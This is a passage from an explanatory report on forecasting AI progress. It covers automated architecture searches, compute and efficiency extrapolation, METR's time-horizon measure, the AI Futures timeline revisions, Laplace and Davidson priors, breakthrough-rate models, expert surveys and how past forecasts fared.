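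In each of 1,773 rounds, ASI-Arch proposed a design, wrote the code, trained a model with 20 million parameters and analysed the result to guide its next proposal. Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the human-made baseline. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs. They scaled five up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet, averaged over 14 tests. Mamba2, a strong human design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

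Those differences are small. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison, mostly because of one test, so random variation may explain much of such gaps. The best design's lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, 15.8 compared with DeltaNet's 17.0, is more convincing. But the system let training runs take up to twice as long as the baseline, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

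Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This doesn't show that the space is inexhaustible, because the system counted every design that met a fixed threshold, and once it had found one good design, it could make many variations that also met it. Of the successful designs found after the first 900 experiments, about 78% were modifications of earlier ones.

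People had also chosen linear attention, the baseline, the data and the tests in advance, and they gave the system about 150 summaries of ideas from roughly 100 papers by human researchers. When they asked a language model to trace the origin of each design element, it attributed about half to those papers.

A newer search, described in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026), used a team of 16 much stronger agents running on GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and kept private notes in addition to a shared record. The team had 80 attempts. Other agents reviewed each proposal before the team used any compute on it, and a scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked but reserved some for agents that had made few attempts.

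Liu and colleagues' best design adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. They trained both at 1.3 billion parameters with the same total FLOP, and the new design did better on language modeling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. This is stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's result because they equalised compute and limited any slowdown per training step to 20%.

The agents could change how the memory stored, updated and retrieved information, but not the number of layers, the width, the rest of the network, the optimizer settings or the training data. The search therefore explored one component of one family of models. Both searches also started with small training runs. Each ASI-Arch candidate used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and each of the team's candidates used about 10^19, so a method whose benefit appears only in much larger runs would have failed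 in either search.

Liu and colleagues' control experiments provide the most informative result on the size of method space. Without the profiles from different fields, the same model with the same tools stopped improving early, even though the full team's results showed that better designs existed. A search can therefore plateau because the searchers think too much alike, and human researchers who share the same training and literature may have the same problem.

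In mathematics, searches for algorithms can get further when people fix less in advance. In August 2026, an AI-based optimizer from Google DeepMind lowered the bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, by 0.00016. Two months later, OpenAI's model, which could construct any kind of argument, lowered it by 0.12, although it still relied on a theory Strassen had created. Unlike a proof, a new way of learning has to be tested in training runs, and the more it differs from existing methods, the harder it is to predict from a small run how it will perform at scale.

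## Extrapolating trends in compute, efficiency and capability

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to assume that recent trends will continue. A forecaster projects effective compute from the growth of physical compute and efficiency, converts it to a capability score using a relation fitted to past models, and finds the date when the score reaches a chosen level.

### A three-year forecast at two rates

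Physical training compute at the frontier has recently grown about fourfold a year. If that continues and efficiency triples each year, effective compute will grow about 12-fold a year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold each year, effective compute will grow about 40-fold.

In the Rosetta Stone analysis, the capability score S rises by 0.168 points (the slope m) whenever the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1. Ho, Denain and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts the score into METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time:

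time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·S − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest, and it explained 85% of the variation. Each extra point on the score multiplies the time horizon by about 40.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Effective compute after three years | Rise in score | Growth of time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,700 times | 1.25 | 100 times |
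| 10 | 64,000 times | 1.86 | 950 times |

If the best model starts with a time horizon of two hours, its horizon after three years is about 200 hours (five working weeks) in the top row and 1,900 hours (nearly a working year) in the bottom row. The formula is based on tasks that take minutes to hours, so both figures are extrapolations far beyond that range.

The dates differ less than the compute does, because the score depends on the logarithm of compute. GPT-5 scored about 0.55 points above GPT-4.5. Three more gains of that size would take 4.0 years at the lower efficiency rate and 2.7 years at the higher one.

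Even that difference comes partly from using the same m in both rows. Frontier scores actually rose by 0.55 points a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), while the table implies 0.42 or 0.62. A forecaster who believes in threefold efficiency gains should therefore raise m to 0.22 to match the past, and one who believes in tenfold gains should lower it to 0.15. The two forecasters then agree about the next three years, unless the growth of physical compute changes:

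| Yearly growth of physical compute | Rise in score over three years, efficiency ×3 | Rise in score over three years, efficiency ×10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 times | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| None | 0.73 | 1.03 |

The disputed efficiency rate therefore matters most for questions about a slowdown in compute growth. A forecaster can extend the present trend without it. In late 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues extended the trend in frontier scores this way, reaching about 4.4 in October 2028. They converted that score to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

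### Counting compute twice

Multiplying the growth rates of compute and efficiency assumes that they are independent, which is false if part of the efficiency gain comes from methods whose benefit depends on scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that gains don't depend on scale because they had too little data to test whether they do.

Suppose efficiency tripled each year while compute grew fourfold. Suppose also that the efficiency gain rises as compute to the power 0.39, as Gundlach's team found for transformers compared with LSTMs. Growth in compute then accounts for a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, of the yearly tripling, and new methods account for the remaining factor of 1.75.

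The usual forecast still works if compute keeps growing fourfold a year. But if compute growth slows to 1.5-fold, the part of the annual efficiency gain that depends on scale shrinks to 1.5^0.39, or 1.17-fold. Effective compute then grows by 1.5 × 1.17 × 1.75, or about 3.1 times a year, instead of the 4.5 times the forecaster would get by multiplying 1.5 by 3. After three years, the forecast is 91-fold growth and the true figure is 29-fold. If compute growth sped up instead, the same mistake would make the forecast too low. An exponent of 0.39 is probably too high for most recent methods, so the real error is likely to be smaller.

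### How METR measures the time horizon

Many forecasters now use the time horizon instead of a benchmark score because it has a unit that people understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time t. In its simplest form the curve is

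p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The constant b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is shorter. If b were 1, it would be a quarter of h.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take a person. The agent usually finishes several times faster. Its 50% success rate doesn't extend to every kind of two-hour job, because the tasks tested are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need no knowledge of a particular company. METR therefore compares the agent to a new hire or freelancer. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

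### From seven months to four or less

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exploratory analysis estimated that growth was about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

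METR revised its task collection in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both versions:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

The choice of starting year has a large effect, which is what one would expect if progress sped up in 2024. The choice of tasks matters too. With the new tasks, one version of GPT-4 lost 57% of its estimated time horizon and GPT-5 gained 55%, which steepened the line although the models themselves hadn't changed. (The top row stays the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models from before 2023.)

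Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

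This could explain part of the speedup, since the best models crossed the easy stretch around 2024, but it can't explain all of it. On METR's new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 3.7 months, and the whole range is above the easy stretch.

Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number wouldn't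 change the trend's slope, but one that grows with task length would. METR may have introduced such an error by using stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data.

### Why the time horizon is getting hard to measure

METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure the best models' time horizons precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those; the times for the other 26 are estimates. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

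In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on capabilities relevant to AI research, and its title describes them as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks that a computer can check still looked exponential, but models were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement.

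In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at such work, and the newest reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a few grades from human judges aren't enough to extrapolate a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

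Very long time horizons also lack a clear meaning. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that most projects lasting months require collaboration, while all the tasks in its measurements are self-contained. METR therefore does not know whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone on a three-year project.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with what companies report about their own work. Naam's extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

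The comparison exaggerates the difference if some internal tasks are impossible or badly specified. If a fifth of all short tasks were impossible, for instance, a model could hardly reach 80% reliability at any length. A 50% threshold would be less sensitive to this. Yet Epoch AI found a similar weakness in a different way when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. Extrapolations of the time horizon are therefore better guides to checkable programming tasks than to the automation of jobs.

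### Forecasts that were too slow

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report was for years the best-known forecast based on compute. Cotra estimated how much compute training a transformative AI system, one with effects comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would take with 2020 methods. Cotra based the estimates on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs while a child grows up and the computation in all of evolution. The report then projected cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050.

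Forecasters now generally think that Cotra's report underestimated algorithmic progress. It assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years, or fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 5-fold from 2020 to 2026. It would fall 730-fold at 3 times a year, and 17-fold at the 1.6 times a year found in small experiments with fixed compute. Cotra's assumption was too low compared with either rate, but the size of the error depends on whether gains that come from growing compute are counted.

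Cotra later made the same kind of error over a much shorter period. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and predicted 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). It came out two and a half months after the five-hour model, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The interval around the Opus 4.6 estimate is wide enough to allow much slower growth, but Cotra concluded that the forecast was far too conservative.

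In two tests on held-out data, extrapolating the earlier trend underestimated later progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line to frontier scores up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were just arriving. The second test uses the time horizon. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the long-run doubling time of seven months gives 146 minutes for November 2025, and a four-month doubling time gives 285. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The long-run trend was therefore too slow, although this test uses only two models and the starting value is uncertain. On most measures, Epoch AI's larger test, described earlier, also favored curves that allow for acceleration.

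### Forecasts that were too fast

AI progress has not always exceeded expectations. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but no very large jump in capability followed.

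In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's final phase, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

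### The AI Futures model and its revisions

The group also maintains a mathematical model, which it revises as data arrive. The model's main early milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the original version, the forecasters chose the time horizon an automated coder would need and converted it into an amount of effective compute. The model then simulated when a company would reach that amount, accounting for AI's help with research along the way.

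Extrapolations of the time horizon depend heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. METR's note accepts the argument that general AI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential, but there is little data on how much faster. Suppose that the time horizon is now 12 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and an automated coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, which is 7.4 doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, getting there takes 30 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 22 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 40. Nobody can reliably detect a 10% change between successive doublings in the existing data.

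*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He had shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required time horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He based the second change on his judgement of how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, not on an extrapolation.

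By August, the group wanted a better basis for its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added methods based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The uplift method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. Coding uplift is closer to what they are forecasting, but the figures come largely from engineers' self-reports.

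The latest revision, on 10 November, followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. From that assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

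Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

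These methods are not independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, which METR published without much of its evidence. The forecast in the top row is also unusual, because the group kept a model that had almost ruled out the observed speedup and selected the few runs that produced it. When the group also required a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later. The group analyzed why the model failed, but it calls that analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. If the speedup came mainly from a delayed gain in reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, much of the revision would lose its basis.

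### When to extend a trend

Extrapolation works best when the inputs can keep growing as they have. If training compute grows fourfold each year, runs will be 64 times larger after three years, so a forecaster has to check whether enough money, chips and electricity will be available. A trend measured while companies were scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base is probably too steep to continue.

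Extrapolation is also more reliable when the mechanism behind a trend is known. Developers can test a scaling law on small runs before paying for a large one, but they have no similar basis for extending the trend in frontier scores over time. That trend may stay straight because new methods keep replacing exhausted ones, but nothing guarantees that the next method will arrive on time or that its gain will be no larger than the last.

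Finally, the measure has to remain usable until the date being forecast. Cotra's median of 24 hours for the end of 2026 was already above the 16 hours at which METR's January tasks become unreliable, so those tasks could never have been used to check it. A combined index such as the ECI stays usable for longer because its makers can add harder benchmarks as models reach high scores on the old ones. However, performance on the work people care about can improve at a different rate from the index.

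## Forecasting advances that nobody can yet describe

Nobody can describe the next important AI method in advance, but forecasters can still estimate how likely one is to arrive. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Both need a record of past cases and a way to measure how often they occur, such as per year or per unit of research effort. There are very few past AI breakthroughs to use, and people disagree about which developments qualify.

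### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. More generally, suppose that n trials have produced s successes, and that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. Before the first trial, Laplace treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the trials, the probability of each value is proportional to p^s·(1 − p)^(n−s). The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over this distribution:

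∫p^(s+1)·(1 − p)^(n−s) dp / ∫p^s·(1 − p)^(n−s) dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the result follows from the identity ∫p^a·(1 − p)^b dp = a!·b!/(a + b + 1)!. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and takes the fraction of successes.

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule of succession to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, so 64 yearly trials had failed by 2020. Under the rule, the chance of success in the next year was therefore 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

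Davidson thinks this figure is too high. Before any research has been done, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of one-year trials. With two-year trials, the chance of success within ten years falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

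Davidson keeps the constant, unknown chance p but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N
- the number of imaginary successes, v, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate
- the date from which to count trials
- what counts as a trial, such as a year or a given increase in research effort

The imaginary record now contains v successes and v·(N − 1) failures. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

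v/(v·N + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1.

To choose N, Davidson looked at other hard problems. For example, eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years, and a notable mathematical conjecture has had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. Davidson considers all the comparisons fairly weak but settles on a chance of 1/300 for the first year, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. With v = 1, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%, with a range of 1.5% to 9%.

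If the yearly chance of developing AGI starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364, so the low forecast comes almost entirely from the initial guess. The long history of failure is therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off, unless one starts from the view that it looked easy in 1956.

The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. If a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 8%, because AI research has grown faster than research in general. If a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run, it rises to about 15%. Davidson's weighted average, which includes a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, is 8%, and other reasonable inputs give 1% to 18%.

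A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining Davidson's model, called the model useless because no event clearly counts as the "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this, because a forecaster can start from a claim such as "a 25% chance within the first 100 years of effort" and work out N from it, whatever the length of a trial, though the starting claim is still a matter of judgement.

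Assuming a constant chance of success is also unrealistic, since a goal may require several steps in order. Davidson tested models with such steps and found that, after a few decades, their results were within a factor of 2 of the simple model's.

A more important limitation is that, by design, the model doesn't account for how capable AI systems already are. The 8% was a starting point for a forecaster to adjust, and anyone who used it unadjusted in 2026 would be discarding most of the evidence. The approach is better suited to questions without such evidence, like the arrival of a method nobody has thought of.

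### Counting large advances

For advances that can happen more than once, the usual model is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year. Divide t years into m short intervals, each with a chance λ·t/m of containing an advance. The chance that none of them does is (1 − λ·t/m)^m, which approaches exp(−λ·t) as the intervals get shorter. Therefore

chance of at least one advance in t years = 1 − exp(−λ·t)

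Suppose the last twelve years brought two large advances, the transformer and reasoning training. Then the average rate, λ, is 1/6 per year. If that rate holds, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is 1 − exp(−5/6), or about 57%.

If the expected number of advances depends on research effort rather than calendar time, and the next five years contain as much effort as the last twelve, we should expect two more advances. The chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86%. Steady growth in effort of about 12% a year is enough for the next five years to match the last twelve. Davidson's preferred indicator, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, had been growing by 11.4% a year.

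However, the 86% assumes that a year of one researcher's work is as likely to produce a large advance as it used to be. If ideas get harder to find, Davidson's clock is more suitable, because it counts percentage increases in total effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of these increases, so the estimate returns to about 57%.

The definition of "large" matters just as much:

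| Advances counted as large | Number in twelve years | Chance of another in five years (calendar) | Chance of another in five years (effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer only | 1 | 34% | 63% |
| Also reasoning training | 2 | 57% | 86% |
| Also the Chinchilla rule and training from human feedback | 4 | 81% | 98% |

Good–Turing estimates have the same weakness, since they depend on how the analyst groups ideas. The estimate here also depends on the starting date. Starting in 2012, to include AlexNet, gives three advances in fifteen years and a 63% chance of another within five years.

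Even if everyone agreed on the count, two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number in twelve years runs from 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the chance of another within five years between 10% and 95%. Laplace's rule, which averages over all possible rates, gives 65% if each year is treated as one trial. The two events also aren't fully independent, since reasoning training built on language models that the transformer had made possible.

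### Sudden jumps in other technologies

An important new method doesn't necessarily make performance jump. To learn how common jumps are, the research group AI Impacts collected cases from the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

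The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions to look for technologies that might have advanced suddenly, and found data on 38 trends. They counted 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, of which 39 were larger than a hundred years. They then judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough to make each jump clear. Fourteen of the 39 largest jumps met this test. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive.

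The 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that it had no formal selection procedure and that its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers a separate sample of 50 technologies. Twelve had big jumps, and the author guesses that about four would meet AI Impacts' standard. That rate of 8% may still be too high.

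Neither of the AI trends in the study jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. Ratings of the best chess programs rose without such a jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which started the deep learning boom, did not produce one in image recognition, although the trend before it covered only two years.

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them rare in a fast-moving field. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump means a 145,000-fold increase. An overnight increase from 12 hours to 2,000 would be only about four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate jump. The study is fairly good evidence against a century's worth of AI progress in one step, but it provides little evidence about smaller jumps that could still disrupt everyone's plans.

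### Mixing scenarios

A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of future to expect can forecast each kind separately and then average the results, weighted by how likely each one is. In symbols, with w for a scenario's weight and F(t) for the chance of reaching a milestone within t years,

F(t) = w₁·F₁(t) + w₂·F₂(t) + w₃·F₃(t)

The scenarios must not overlap, and their weights must add up to 1. Past trends already include some large advances, such as reasoning training, so the scenario "a better method arrives" must cover only methods that raise progress above the trend. Otherwise the forecaster counts the same advances twice.

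In this example, the milestone is AI that can do all AI research, and all the numbers are invented:

| Scenario | Weight | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods continue | 50% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| A better method arrives | 25% | 25% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Progress stalls | 25% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Mixture | 100% | 9% | 44% | 74% | 85% |

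Compared with the first row alone, the mixture nearly doubles the chance of reaching the milestone within two years and raises the chance of not reaching it within ten years from 5% to 26%. The median changes by only about a year.

Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose the average gap between large advances is equally likely to be two years or eighteen, rather than known to be six. The chance of an advance within a year rises from 15% to 22%, and the chance of none in twenty years rises from 4% to 16%.

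Someone who doesn't know when an advance will come should give more weight to both early and late dates than a forecaster who is confident of one scenario. People often treat their ignorance as a reason to expect only one or the other. Some conclude that the advance must be far away because we don't know how to build it, and others that it must be close because we can't rule out a breakthrough next year.

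### What experts expect

Experts may know things that counts of past events don't capture. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 survey. To count as AGI in the survey's question about it, a system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

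The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so on these forecasts AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

The survey also asked whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as whether it does. A similar question caused confusion earlier. An update to *Introducing LEAP* explains that the institute had to reword a result because the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say that AI progress had been rapid by 2030, not that rapid progress had a 23% chance. Survey results also depend on statistical choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains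 that analysts of another large survey have to use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's few answers and to combine the curves.

Leaders of AI companies expect much earlier dates. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expects full AGI three to six years later. The news site Digg reports that on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65%. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Legg's co-founder Hassabis expects AGI with a broad range of human abilities in two to three years. In March 2025, Anthropic officially forecast AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as discussed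 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Legg's minimal AGI has to match typical people, while the AI in LEAP's definition has to beat most professionals at their own jobs. Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though, because Anthropic's standard is also very high.

### How well such forecasts have done

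In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a large forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had been settled. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The same people were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm.

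Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI fairly soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. They expected three leading companies' combined annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

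The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

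Todd finds that company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, since advances they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. If Legg's 13 months also took up to three times as long, minimal AGI would arrive by early 2030. This correction is very rough because Todd's scoring is informal and covers only 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists prominent public predictions. Only one of the five predictions settled by September 2026 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, the site picks the most prominent predictions, and these are likely to be the boldest.

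This record justifies moving forecasts of test scores earlier, or at least not setting them later than the trend implies. It is much weaker evidence about the date of AGI. Many of the errors shared one cause, the acceleration after 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with people's views on long-term risks. Among the forecasters for 2025, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

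### Does needing a breakthrough mean a long wait?

Many people who think present methods can't lead to AGI conclude that it must be decades away. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum post, makes one version of this argument. It lists abilities such as continual learning, world models and hierarchical planning, and its author suspects that most people would predict later dates for AGI if they forecast each of these separately.

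Needing a breakthrough doesn't by itself imply a long wait. At one large advance every six years, the median wait for the next is 4.2 years. The argument needs another premise, such as that only some advances would help or that several have to come one after another. The table uses the same rate to compare these cases:

| What is missing | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
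| Any one large advance | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| One of a particular kind, which a quarter of large advances belong to | 19% | 34% | 57% |
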